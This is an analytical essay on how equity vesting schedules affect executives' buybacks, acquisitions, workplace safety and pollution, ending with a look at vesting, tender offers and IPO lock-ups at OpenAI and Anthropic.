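Share returns over the next few years can't show whether an investment cut harmed the company, as Edmans, Fang and Huang explain in the 2022 published version of *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*. Companies report investment once a quarter, so there is no clear date from which to measure the response to a cut. Dropping good projects should eventually disappoint investors, but returns over several years also depend on many other decisions, and the effect of a cut of 0.05% of assets would be too small to detect.

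The closest evidence is about earnings forecasts rather than vesting. Edmans, Fang and Huang cite a 2009 study by Bhojraj and colleagues of companies that narrowly beat analysts' forecasts with the help of low research spending, low advertising or flattering accounting. These companies' shares at first did 2% to 4% better than those of companies that narrowly missed without such help, then 15% to 41% worse over the next three years. Terry found that companies that just met forecasts had slower growth in research spending and less patenting afterward, so some of the lost research would probably have produced results. But a company that spends little on research may do worse later because it has few good ideas.

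### Why buybacks and acquisitions are easier to judge

Edmans, Fang and Huang then studied share buybacks and acquisitions, two other ways executives can raise the share price.

A buyback is an investment whose return anyone can look up. Suppose a company has 10 million shares that trade at $100 but are worth $80. It spends $100 million buying back a million of them. The other nine million shares are now worth $77.78 each, so the shareholders who stayed have lost $20 million to those who sold. If the shares had been worth $120, the shareholders who stayed would have gained $20 million. Later returns therefore show whether the company paid too much, even if the buyback didn't cause those returns.

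An acquisition has an announcement date and is often large enough to affect the buyer's share price for years. In June 2012 the software company Bazaarvoice bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. Executives had written internally that the deal would leave them with "literally, no other competitors." Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust case, which forced the company to sell PowerReviews, and the shares fell below $7. If the executives suspected a lawsuit would follow, they could still sell before it was filed.

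### How much more companies buy when equity vests

The study covers about 280,000 monthly observations of US chief executives between 2006 and 2015. The researchers estimated vesting dates as in the earlier investment study, but by month rather than quarter, and collected monthly buyback data by hand from company filings. They counted acquisitions worth at least $5 million. The table shows what happened in months when vesting equity was one standard deviation, or about $950,000, higher.

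| Outcome in the month | Usual level | Change with more vesting equity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a buyback | 24.5% | 1.2 percentage points higher |
| Chance of a buyback larger than average | 14.1% | 1.2 percentage points higher |
| Shares bought back, % of the company's market value | 0.10% | 0.01% higher |
| Chance of announcing an acquisition | 5.7% | 0.2 percentage points higher |

The extra buybacks come to about $500,000 a month at a company of average size (a market value of $5.5 billion). The study also gives an annual figure of $6 million, but this assumes that an extra $950,000 vests every month, and more than 85% of the months in the data had no vesting.

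The increase in acquisitions came entirely from deals paid for in cash. Investors prefer these deals, with the buyer's shares rising by an average of 1.42%, compared with 0.45% for deals paid for in stock. Executives can't easily time an acquisition to a particular month, but the link with vesting also held when the researchers analyzed the data by quarter.

Seasonal patterns could also explain these links if companies do more of everything in certain months. To test this, the researchers dropped every month in which no equity vested. In the remaining months, companies still bought back more shares when more equity vested, and the link with acquisitions held in two of three tests. This makes seasonal patterns a less likely explanation, though a company's busiest month could also be the one in which most equity vests.

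The link between vesting and buybacks was just as clear in quarters when the company hadn't cut investment. Executives therefore seem to use buybacks as a separate way of raising the share price, rather than as a way of using cash left over from investment cuts. So poor returns after buybacks can't show that cutting research was a mistake.

### Returns in the following years

The next table shows how a company's shares performed against the market after a buyback or acquisition when one standard deviation more equity was vesting. The brackets give the statistical significance level.

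| Year after the event | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44% lower (1% level) | 0.25% lower (10% level) |
| Second | 0.44% lower (1% level) | 0.24% lower (10% level) |
| Third | 0.19% lower (10% level) | Not significant |
| Fourth | Not significant | Not significant |

When the researchers compare each company with its industry, or with companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the results for the first two years after a buyback still hold, but the third-year result doesn't.

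The evidence on acquisitions is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The summary reports lower returns for four years, and all 12 estimates (four separate years, each against three benchmarks) are negative, but only five are statistically significant, three of them only at the 10% level. The link became much stronger when the researchers looked only at months in which some equity vested. They argue that an executive wouldn't risk a bad acquisition for a small amount of vesting equity.

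Goodwill write-offs provide a further check on acquisitions. When a company pays more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill. If it later decides the business is worth less, it must write off some of that goodwill, which suggests that it overpaid. Over four years, companies wrote off an average of about 15% of the value of their acquisitions. One standard deviation more vesting equity was associated with write-offs 0.38 percentage points higher, or $380,000 more on a $100 million deal. These figures include all the goodwill a company wrote off in that period, so some of it may come from older acquisitions.

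### Did executives think the shares were cheap?

When more equity was vesting, buybacks followed slightly better returns in the previous month, whereas executives who believed the shares were cheap would tend to buy after the price had fallen. The shares then did worse over the next two years, so the usual defense of a buyback, that the shares are cheap, was wrong on average.

In months when their equity vested, chief executives also sold more than twice as much stock in the two trading days after a buyback announcement as in the two days before, and twice as much over 20 days. These figures exclude sales made to pay tax on the vesting shares. An executive who thinks the company should buy its shares at today's price has a reason not to sell their own. They might still sell to diversify, but that doesn't explain why they waited for the announcement. Trading windows might explain the timing,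 if companies announce buybacks with their earnings and let executives sell only in the following days.

The gains are small, as they were for earnings guidance. Share prices rose an average of 1.8% around buyback announcements and 0.92% around acquisitions. Edmans, Fang and Huang multiply these increases by the value of a year's vesting equity and get gains of $58,250 and $28,562. To make that much, an executive would have to sell the whole year's vesting equity at the higher price. Average sales were only $177,160 a month, on which a 1.8% rise is worth about $3,200.

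### What the returns can't settle

Buybacks did not cause most of the lower returns that followed them. In a month when a company bought back shares, it bought 0.41% of its market value on average, or about $23 million at a $5.5 billion company. The returns in the table add up to a shortfall of about 1.07% over three years, or $59 million. Spending $23 million on shares could hardly destroy $59 million of value, even if the shares became worthless. The shares were probably already overpriced by about 1%, so the company overpaid by 1% of $23 million, or roughly $240,000. The shareholders who sold, perhaps including the chief executive, received that money. The loss would be larger if the company gave up good projects to pay for the buyback, but we can't tell from returns whether it did.

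An acquisition can do much more harm because it can change the whole business. That makes it more plausible that bad acquisitions caused the lower returns that followed them, but the statistical evidence is weaker for acquisitions.

Measuring vesting equity in dollars also creates a problem. If 10,000 shares vest every March, they are worth most in the year when the share price is highest, and returns after a peak tend to be poor. The main estimates compare each company's returns with its own average over the decade, so they could show low returns after heavy vesting even if vesting had no effect. The researchers found only weak results when they used a measure that doesn't depend on the price, whether any equity vested at all. Their explanation, that small amounts don't tempt executives, is reasonable, but a price effect would produce the same pattern.

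Ranking companies only against others in the same month avoids this problem. Among companies that bought back shares, the 20% with the most vesting equity did no worse than similar companies in the first year and 0.99% worse in the second. The second-year result therefore looks more reliable than the first-year result. Ideally, though, the comparison would be with companies that bought back shares when little equity was vesting.

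Finally, the results require investors to overlook the vesting, or what it means, for a year or more. If they understood it, they would mark the shares down at the announcement, and later returns would be normal. Edmans, Fang and Huang reply that vesting schedules are hard to piece together from company filings and that most people look only at how much executives earn. But when a test finds that investors made a predictable mistake, the test may instead have used the wrong benchmark for normal returns.

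The study is still the best evidence that executives' actions around vesting dates can harm shareholders who keep their shares. Its evidence that executives act in their own interest is stronger than its evidence that this does companies much harm.

### Profits and share prices across the economy

If short-term incentives did serious damage at many companies, the damage should eventually appear in national statistics, and several academics argue that it hasn't. They are responding to critics of short-termism in general, who blame quarterly reporting, rapid share trading and activist investors as well as vesting.

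Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that people have long criticized US companies for short-termism. Two Harvard professors wrote around 1980 that American companies were giving up their technological lead for short-term returns, and others repeated the warning in the 1990s. Enough time has passed for the long-term harm to appear, but US corporate profits are close to their highest share of the economy since 1951.

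High profits count against the most alarming predictions, but they don't show whether companies would have done better with more investment. Profits may also have risen because of globalization, new technology, weaker competition or a smaller share of income going to workers. A company with few competitors can neglect investment for years and remain very profitable.

Kaplan's next argument is about share prices. In a simple valuation model, the ratio of price to earnings is:

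*P* / *E* = 1 / (*R* − *g*)

Here *R* is the return investors require and *g* is the long-run growth rate they expect. If companies were neglecting the future, *g* should be low, and so should the ratio. In 2017 one widely used version of the ratio was 28.7, compared with a historical median of 16.1, so *R* − *g* had fallen from about 6.2% to 3.5%.

The high price-earnings ratio could mean that investors expected faster growth or that they accepted lower returns. Kaplan accepts that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates may have fallen by about three percentage points since the early 1980s, which is enough to explain the whole change in the ratio. But he replies that price-earnings ratios have usually been lower when real interest rates were very low. The high ratio is therefore hard for critics of short-termism to explain, but it doesn't show that expected growth was unharmed.

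Kaplan also looks at venture capital funds, which invest in young companies for five to ten years or more. If listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, these funds should have grown quickly and earned exceptional returns. In most years since 1980, investors committed 0.1% to 0.2% of the stock market's value to them, with no upward trend apart from the internet boom. Funds raised between 1999 and 2002 did worse than the S&P 500, and those raised between 2003 and 2008 did only slightly better.

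Funds raised from 2009 to 2013 had done about 20% better than the S&P 500 by the end of 2016, which is less helpful to his case. He also argues that venture capital can't easily expand, because the best returns go to a few skilled firms. If so, the lack of growth may reflect a shortage of skilled investors rather than a shortage of neglected projects. Many projects also make sense only inside an existing company, such as improving an engine it already makes, so a venture fund can't pay for them.

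His most persuasive examples are companies that investors supported through years of losses. More than 180 biotechnology companies went public between 2013 and 2016, and only 4% were profitable. Stein's model predicts this kind of patience with young companies, so the examples are less reassuring about mature ones.

### Payouts and research spending

Critics often point to the cash that companies hand to shareholders. From 2007 to 2016, S&P 500 companies spent $4.2 trillion on buybacks and $2.8 trillion on dividends, a total equal to 96% of their profits. That seems to leave almost nothing to invest.

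*Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (Fried and Wang, 2018) shows that this is misleading, because companies also issue shares. The same companies issued $3.3 trillion in shares, which reduces their net payout to 50% of profits. For all listed companies, the net payout was 41%. Profits are also calculated after subtracting research spending, so a company can pay out all its profits and still have a large research budget.

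Much of the new stock went to employees. A company that pays an engineer $100,000 in shares receives no cash, but it saves $100,000 in wages. If it then spends $100,000 buying back shares, it has spent no more than if it had paid the engineer in cash. Together, all listed companies issued about $2.3 trillion of stock as pay over the decade, more than the $1.6 trillion they sold for cash.

Spending on research and equipment also reached a record in dollars and its highest level relative to sales since the late 1990s. Companies' cash holdings grew from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion. Fried and Wang (2021) found a similar pattern in the European Union, where net payouts were moderate and investment rose.

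These figures are good evidence against the claim that buybacks have drained companies of cash. They are weak evidence about the effects of vesting, because an executive may postpone a project to raise earnings even when the company has enough cash to fund it. A company could also build up cash because it has too little ambition. Fried and Wang acknowledge that some companies may pay out too much under pressure from shareholders.

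*Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (Roe, 2020) tests the complaint about short-termism against changes over time. The average investor on the New York Stock Exchange held a share for about three years in 1980 and about one year by 2000. Campaigns by activist investors rose from almost none in the early 1990s to about 300 a year. If these pressures did great harm, research should have suffered, yet corporate research spending rose from about 1% of GDP in the 1970s to almost 1.8%. *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (Roe, 2022) recognizes that this leaves the harder question of whether research is growing fast enough.

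US spending on buildings and equipment did fall relative to GDP, but since 1970 it has fallen about twice as fast in other rich countries, most of which depend less on the stock market. This makes it unlikely that pressure from the stock market caused most of the US decline. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since US investment might have fallen even less without that pressure. Roe thinks the 2008 financial crisis better explains the recent weakness. US factories were using only 75% of their capacity in early 2017, down from 81% before the crisis, so many had little reason to buy more machines.

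### Small effects and national totals

These arguments are much stronger against a large effect than a small one. Suppose vesting and similar pressures reduce research spending by 3% at every company, which is about what one reading of the quarterly records implies for a quarter with heavy vesting. Without those pressures, research would have risen to about 1.85% of GDP instead of 1.8%. Nobody could tell from the national figures which level was normal. If the pressures had been equally strong in the 1970s, they wouldn't have affected the trend.

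Terry's published estimate of 0.05 percentage points of lost growth a year would leave the economy about 1.7% smaller over the 35 years that Kaplan discusses. That is a lot of money, but the loss would be almost impossible to see in a chart. Bunker (2016), in *The potential costs of “short-termism” to U.S. economic growth*, reports 0.1% from an earlier draft of Terry's paper, and finds the evidence about individual companies quite convincing but the effect on growth open to debate.

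Roe (2022), in *Stock Market Short-Termism*, largely accepts that some companies are short-sighted, but argues that the strongest studies generally find small losses and that many others find none where one would expect them. He also warns against adding up individual companies' losses to estimate the loss to the economy. If one drug maker shelves a promising compound, a competitor may develop something similar, and the economy loses little. He gives quickly vesting options as an example of an incentive whose effect on some companies may not show up in the economy as a whole.

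This is a good reason for lawmakers to hesitate before restricting buybacks or setting minimum vesting periods. It matters less to the drug maker's shareholders, who have lost the compound whether or not a competitor develops one. Flammer and Bansal's finding that share prices rose when shareholders narrowly approved long-term pay is also evidence about individual companies. A board choosing a vesting schedule needs to know what will happen at its own company, which it can't learn from national statistics.

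Competitors can make up for only some cuts. They can develop a drug or open a store, but they can't maintain another company's machinery or train its staff. Roe's 2020 article also excludes cases in which a company gains by harming its workers or neighbors, since the harm may never affect its own shareholders. An executive who saves money this way before selling shares may not lower the share price, even years later.

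## Workplace safety and pollution near earnings targets

Unvested equity does less to deter cuts to maintenance or pollution control when they mostly harm workers and neighbors. In the earlier example, an executive selling $1 million of stock and keeping $7 million would accept a loss to the company of up to $1.4 million. If the company bore only a tenth of the harm from a safety cut, the same executive would accept total harm of up to $14 million.

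Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so researchers have studied injuries and toxic releases instead. Most of these researchers focus on companies whose earnings exactly matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by a cent or two, because these companies are the most likely to have strained to reach the target.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) uses injury reports from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the data include more than 35,000 annual reports from individual factories, warehouses and other sites at 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. The data exclude financial and regulated companies.

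In one study, sites whose parent company met the earnings forecast, or beat it by up to two cents, had a median of 4.24 injuries or illnesses a year per 100 workers. The median was 3.69 at sites whose parent missed the forecast or beat it by more. That is about one injury or illness for every 24 workers, compared with one for every 27.

The raw gap is 15%, but some of it may arise because companies with steady earnings land close to their forecasts more often and may also run more dangerous workplaces. Caskey and Ozel's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts the difference at roughly 12%, while UCLA Anderson Review gives a range of 5% to 15% after adjusting for other factors. At a company with 10,000 workers, a 12% difference would mean about 44 more injuries a year.

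The comparison with both other groups makes some innocent explanations less likely. If injuries rose because business was booming, companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should also have had high injury rates, and if they rose because companies were in trouble, rates should have been highest at companies that missed. But the injury reports are annual, so they can't show whether workers got hurt in the weeks when managers were trying to reach a target. They also omit minor injuries, and managers under pressure may discourage workers from reporting more serious ones.

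### Faster work or less spending on safety

Caskey and Ozel found some evidence that employees worked harder at companies that just met forecasts, where output per employee was higher. At those companies, 10% more output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to other companies. On that estimate, output per employee would have to more than double to explain a 12% gap in injuries. The true link may be stronger, because company-wide output is a crude measure of how fast people work at one factory, but a heavier workload is probably only part of the explanation.

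The companies may also have spent less on safety. Among those that just met forecasts, injuries were higher when discretionary spending per employee was unusually low. This evidence is indirect, because company accounts combine safety training and supervision with advertising, office expenses and other costs. But it fits the 2003 survey of finance chiefs, most of whom said their company might cut spending such as maintenance to reach a target.

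Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers lose sight of safety because an earnings target is close and an accident seems unlikely. Injuries could then rise without executives having decided to accept more of them. If so, making executives wait longer for their pay might not help much, since it can't deter them from taking a risk they haven't noticed.

Later researchers have found similar patterns in how companies treat their workers. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies that short sellers had targeted. In another study, companies that just met forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, such as denying overtime pay. Foster School of Business' *When Companies Scramble to Meet Earnings Targets, Who Pays the Price?* describes work by Carnahan, McVay and Rabier, who found more labor violations at worksites with a higher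 share of non-white frontline workers. Violations at these sites rose further when the company was trying to meet an earnings target.

### Toxic releases

*Meet, beat, and pollute* (Thomas, Yao, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) applies a similar test to pollution. Many US plants must report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. The study covers 4,518 plants belonging to 559 companies from 1994 to 2018. It compares each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies can't explain the results. It also accounts for industry-wide changes in each year.

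Companies released about 15% more toxic chemicals in years when they met the annual earnings forecast or beat it by up to two cents. At the median company, which released 43,100 pounds a year, that is an extra 6,600 pounds. A slightly different formula raises the estimate to about 25%, and the same formula applied plant by plant gives only about 8%.

Releases didn't rise when companies missed by a lot or beat forecasts comfortably. Production didn't rise unusually in the years when companies just met forecasts, so the extra pollution doesn't seem to have come from making more goods. The cost of goods fell relative to sales, which is consistent with plants spending less on pollution control, since companies count most of that spending in the cost of goods. The researchers found no unusual cuts to research or advertising at these companies, which may be because manufacturers find pollution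 control easier to cut.

The researchers' example is the chip maker Texas Instruments, which narrowly met its earnings forecast in 2009 but not in the six surrounding years. In 2009 it released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride. Plants usually remove this gas with scrubbers, which they can switch off and back on. The researchers estimate that treating the extra gas would have cost about ten cents a share before tax. They had no data on how the company used its scrubbers, and they took the cost, $20.6 million a ton, from figures for another chip maker, Intel. The study as a whole measures releases but not spending on pollution control.

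*Short-Termist Carbon Emissions* (Maeckle, 2024) found that carbon emissions grew 4.3 to 4.99 percentage points faster at companies that just met profit targets than at those that just missed. In Maeckle's model of how managers choose emissions, removing short-term incentives lowers emissions by 2.19% but also profits by 0.43%. As in Terry's model of research spending, short-term pressure benefits shareholders while harming other people, so a board that cared only about shareholders would have no reason to remove it.

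### From earnings targets to share sales

These studies show that companies may trade safety for short-run results, but they don't show that vesting leads them to do it. An earnings target puts pressure on managers throughout a company, whereas a vesting date matters mainly to the people whose equity is vesting. The two pressures can also occur at different times, since a large grant can vest in a quarter when earnings are far above the forecast.

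Edmans and colleagues found that companies with more vesting equity were slightly more likely to narrowly beat earnings targets. Even if the increase were as large as 4 percentage points, and injury rates were 12% higher in each additional case, the average injury rate would rise by only about 0.5%.

If executives cut pollution control before selling shares, the cost of goods should fall relative to sales when equity vests. The quarterly records showed no such fall, but the sample includes many companies with little pollution to control, so a cut at a few manufacturers could easily have gone unnoticed.

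No study seems to relate scheduled vesting to injuries, toxic releases or product recalls. Fu, Shen and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Horizon to Sustainability*, using ratings of corporate social responsibility. The ratings count a company's strengths and subtract its weaknesses in six areas, including the environment, employee relations and product safety. The study covers 1,144 large and mid-sized US companies from 1998 to 2018, though the vesting data begin in 2002.

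A company's rating was lower in years when more of its chief executive's equity was due to vest, a result significant at the 1% level. Ratings were higher when chief executives had to wait longer for their pay. An average wait about a year longer went with a rating 0.13 points higher, equivalent to one more strength, or one fewer weakness, at about one company in eight. Fu and colleagues report that the link with longer waits also holds when they use data on carbon emissions.

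The ratings are a poor substitute for direct measures of harm. They change slowly, because an accident can lower a company's rating for years, so it is surprising that the equity vesting in a single year would affect them. Thomas and colleagues found that companies with better environmental ratings pollute less on average but increase their pollution more in years when they just meet earnings forecasts. A company can therefore have a good rating in the same years that it cuts back on pollution control.

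Fu and colleagues also used the accounting rule FAS 123-R and again found that shorter waits for pay led to lower ratings. That test covers only 487 companies, and it measures how quickly new grants vested, whereas the rule mainly led companies to speed up the vesting of old grants. In a separate test, companies were more likely to disclose donations when equity was close to vesting, which fits the earlier finding that they release more good news in vesting months.

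Evidence on pollution comes from capital gains taxes, which discourage executives from selling shares. A chief executive whose shares have risen from $20 to $120 owes tax on a gain of $100 a share when selling. The top federal rate fell from 20% to 15% in 2003, which cut the maximum federal tax on that gain from $20 to $15 a share.

Xu, Li and colleagues, in *CEOs' Capital Gains Taxes and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found that companies produced less toxic waste when their chief executives would owe more tax if they sold their shares. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of tax burden was associated with 6.9% less waste, weighted by toxicity. After the 2003 tax cut, waste rose more at companies whose chief executives had previously faced the largest tax bills. Before the cut, waste had followed similar trends at these companies and the others, which makes it more likely that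 the tax change caused the difference.

Like a vesting date, the tax cut made selling stock more attractive, but it lasted for years, whereas a vesting date affects one quarter most strongly. Xu and colleagues also emphasize risk more than timing. An executive who keeps a lot of company stock has more to lose from a lawsuit or a large fine, and so has a reason to avoid pollution even without planning to sell soon. Their result suggests that company stock can restrain executives when the company is likely to pay for the damage eventually.

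Stock options can have the opposite effect. They reward risk because their holders share in large gains but not large losses. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* measured how much chief executives gain when their company's shares become more volatile. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, a one standard deviation increase in this measure was associated with 6.7% more workplace violations and 5.5% higher penalties at 1,916 US companies between 2000 and 2018.

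Wowak, Mannor and Wowak found a similar pattern in product safety. Among food, beverage and medical device companies, those that gave chief executives more of their pay in options were more likely to recall products later, according to NC State's summary of the study. These results concern the type of equity more than the vesting date. A company that replaced its options with RSUs on the same schedule would weaken the reward for risk without changing when executives could sell.

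### Unions, regulators and liability

Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker where injuries cost companies more or where workers had more protection. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That would offset about half of the 12% gap. Unions negotiate and help enforce safety rules. They may also make workers more willing to report injuries, in which case the true difference is larger.

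Injury rates at these companies were also 4.8% lower in states where workers' compensation insurance is expensive. Insurers raise a company's premiums when its safety record gets worse, so the company pays for some of the harm itself. Companies that relied heavily on government contracts had lower injury rates too, probably because governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records.

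Monitoring seems to matter even more for pollution. Thomas and colleagues found no increase in releases of ozone or lead, which regulators monitor in real time. Few companies in the sample release either one, so the researchers might have missed a modest increase, but they also found no increase in sulfur dioxide releases, which are also closely monitored. The extra releases went into the air, where they are harder to trace than in water or on land. Within a company, releases rose less at plants that had polluted heavily or faced enforcement action before, perhaps because plants with clean records can pollute more without attracting attention.

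Liu and colleagues found that in China, companies controlled by the central government emitted more sulfur dioxide when they just met earnings forecasts, but other companies did not. Local regulators enforce China's pollution rules and have little power over centrally controlled companies. Xu and colleagues likewise found that executives' taxes affected toxic waste more where environmental regulators were less strict.

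UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which sites that executives could reach easily normally had fewer workplace violations, but had more when the company was under pressure to meet a forecast. An executive who visits often can enforce safety rules, but can also push people to work faster.

Taking a company off the stock market may improve workplace safety. The same article reports that listed companies' safety records improved in the two years after private equity firms bought them. The companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, and their new owners planned to resell them within a few years to buyers who would first inspect their safety records.

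## Vesting, tender offers and lock-ups at AI companies

Most of the research so far covers executives of listed companies, who can usually sell shares soon after they vest. Staff at Meta and Google DeepMind are in a similar position, because Meta and DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, are both listed. At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees have often had to hold vested equity until the company arranged a sale. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and a timetable of lock-up releases now determines when its founders and staff can sell.

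### Shorter cliffs at OpenAI and xAI

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its vesting cliff for new employees from the usual twelve months to six, and in December 2025 it told staff it was abolishing the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, made a similar change in the summer of 2025. The information comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

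Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before they received any equity. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, attributes the change to competition for AI researchers, which had given them more bargaining power. Both reasons could be true, since recruits should prefer an offer without a cliff.

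Suppose the earlier grant of 40,000 units, worth $4 million, vests monthly over four years. An employee who loses their job after five months gets nothing if the grant has a six- or twelve-month cliff. Without a cliff, they keep about 4,170 units, worth $417,000 at the original price.

Laux proposed reducing chief executives' fear of dismissal by letting some options vest early but making the executives wait to exercise them. OpenAI's new employees are in a similar position, because their equity starts to vest early but they can't sell it until the company arranges a sale. The comparison is loose because few new employees decide how to divide a company's budget, as Laux's executive does.

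At a listed company, abolishing the cliff would also remove the largest single vesting date in a standard grant, and with it the strongest temptation to raise the share price for a few days. This matters much less while OpenAI is private. The change also reduces the equity that employees forfeit by resigning early, as accelerated vesting did for executives in 2005.

### Tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic

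According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), OpenAI held at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, and its employees received more than $9 billion. Anthropic, a younger company, has held fewer. Its first was in May 2025, after investors valued the company at $58 billion.

In February 2026 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former employees at a valuation of about $350 billion. The sale could have reached $5 billion to $6 billion, depending on participation, Gülen reported in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (2026). Employees kept shares ahead of the expected listing, so the sale fell short of the $6 billion that investors wanted, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*.

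Employees who turned down Anthropic's tender offer and waited did well. The company was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed, more than four times its valuation in the tender offer, although each share gained somewhat less because the company had issued new ones in between. Many of these employees seem to have been waiting for a better date to sell, so they may have cared a great deal about the price at the listing, even though they had no reason to care about a brief rise in the price on the date of the tender offer.

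Tender offer prices also respond to company results differently from market prices, because they can be based on an earlier valuation. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning an offer based on its March valuation of $730 billion. Cutting costs in April or May would not have raised the price of that offer. An executive who wanted a higher price would have had to impress investors before they agreed to the March valuation.

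Vesting dates matter little under this arrangement. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-share data company Caplight, said that many OpenAI employees would be "fully vested and holding on for a while" before they could sell. Vesting can still matter because of tax, which employees may owe on stock they have had no chance to sell. Those employees have more reason to sell at the next opportunity, whatever the price.

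Tender offers would be a poor substitute for vesting dates in a study of investment. Boards usually fix vesting dates years ahead, but a private company can hold a tender offer just after a successful funding round. If the company also changed its research budget around then, the new money could explain both the budget change and the tender offer.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above the expected range of $70 to $78. It offered 980 million shares worth $81 billion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). Trading began the next day at $111.50, but the share price had fallen to $81.91 by November 24, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

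Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for $280 million. The banks that ran the offering paid them $83 a share, less a fee, so their proceeds were fixed before trading began. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold only about 1.4% of his shares. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the other founders have almost identical holdings of about 240 million shares each.

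Other insiders didn't have to wait the usual 180 days either. From the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares. The limit was 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, which implies a total of about 3.15 billion shares, worth around $260 billion at the offering price. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 current employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably own far more than recent ones.

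Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its staff sold, because ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. The company's eight directors and officers must report theirs, and by November 26 none had reported selling shares on the market, according to Novaknown. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offering price.

The table shows when more shares become available. The share counts come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), except the last, which is calculated from the founders' holdings.

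| Date | Who can sell | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Staff and other insiders, but not founders | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | Mainly larger holders | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Mainly larger holders | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | Mainly larger holders | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | Mainly larger holders | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Several groups, including staff | 1.7 billion |
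| About mid-May 2027 | Founders | About 480 million |

The entries for December to February are partly inferred. Novaknown reports that larger holders can begin selling on December 15, while employees must wait for the 2026 results to sell another 35% of their holdings. If that percentage applies to the whole group that could sell on the first day, it comes to about 1.1 billion shares, or nearly two thirds of the shares released after the results.

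The dates in December, January and February are 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, the document that sets out the terms of the offering. These are the earliest possible dates for sales, which are subject to further caps and conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which describes the November 10 draft.

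After the 2026 results, more shares can be sold roughly every two weeks following each earnings report, until all of them can be sold about a year after the listing. The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that holders could receive from options, RSUs and convertible notes.

### How a lock-up moves the date that matters

Suppose an Anthropic employee had 20,000 vested shares when the company listed, and the percentages apply equally to everyone. The employee could sell 2,000 shares on the first day and another 7,000 after the 2026 results. If 1,000 more shares vest in December, they join the shares still locked up.

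A brief 5% rise in the share price from $83 would therefore be worth nothing to this employee in December, even though shares vest that month. The same rise would be worth about $29,000 after the results, when 7,000 shares become available. A researcher who measured short-term incentives at Anthropic by the vesting schedule would look for them in the wrong quarter.

Because releases are linked to earnings reports, holders also don't need guidance or other early news to raise the price before they sell. Anthropic's staff can sell on the second full trading day after the results come out. Results for the fourth quarter of 2026 therefore matter more to staff than results for the quarter in which they sell. Blackout periods already have a similar effect at many listed companies, but the end of a blackout period doesn't usually release years of accumulated shares at once.

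Few employees can affect a company's results, so the dates when founders can sell are more important. Around mid-May 2027, each founder will be able to sell 29% of their shares, or roughly 69 million, which would be worth about $5.7 billion at $83 a share. Anthropic will probably have just published its results for the first quarter of 2027.

The earlier formula gives an idea of how much stronger the founders' incentive could be in May than at the listing. It compares the shares an executive sells now with the shares they keep:

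| Sale | Share of holding sold | Lasting fall accepted for a temporary 1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Founders at the listing | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| Executive in the earlier example | 12.5% | 0.14% |
| Founders in May, selling the maximum | 29% | 0.41% |

These are upper limits. The May figure assumes the founders sell everything they can, though they may sell very little. Their small sale at the listing is some evidence of patience, but a larger one might have alarmed buyers, so it isn't a reliable guide to what they will do in May.

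The founders have also said they intend to give 80% of their equity to charity. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元，售股后仍保持公司控制权* (2026), says the pledge is voluntary and they can withdraw it. A founder who plans to donate shares over many years has less reason to care about the price in any one week, but may still want a high price when they donate or when the charity sells, because it makes the gift larger.

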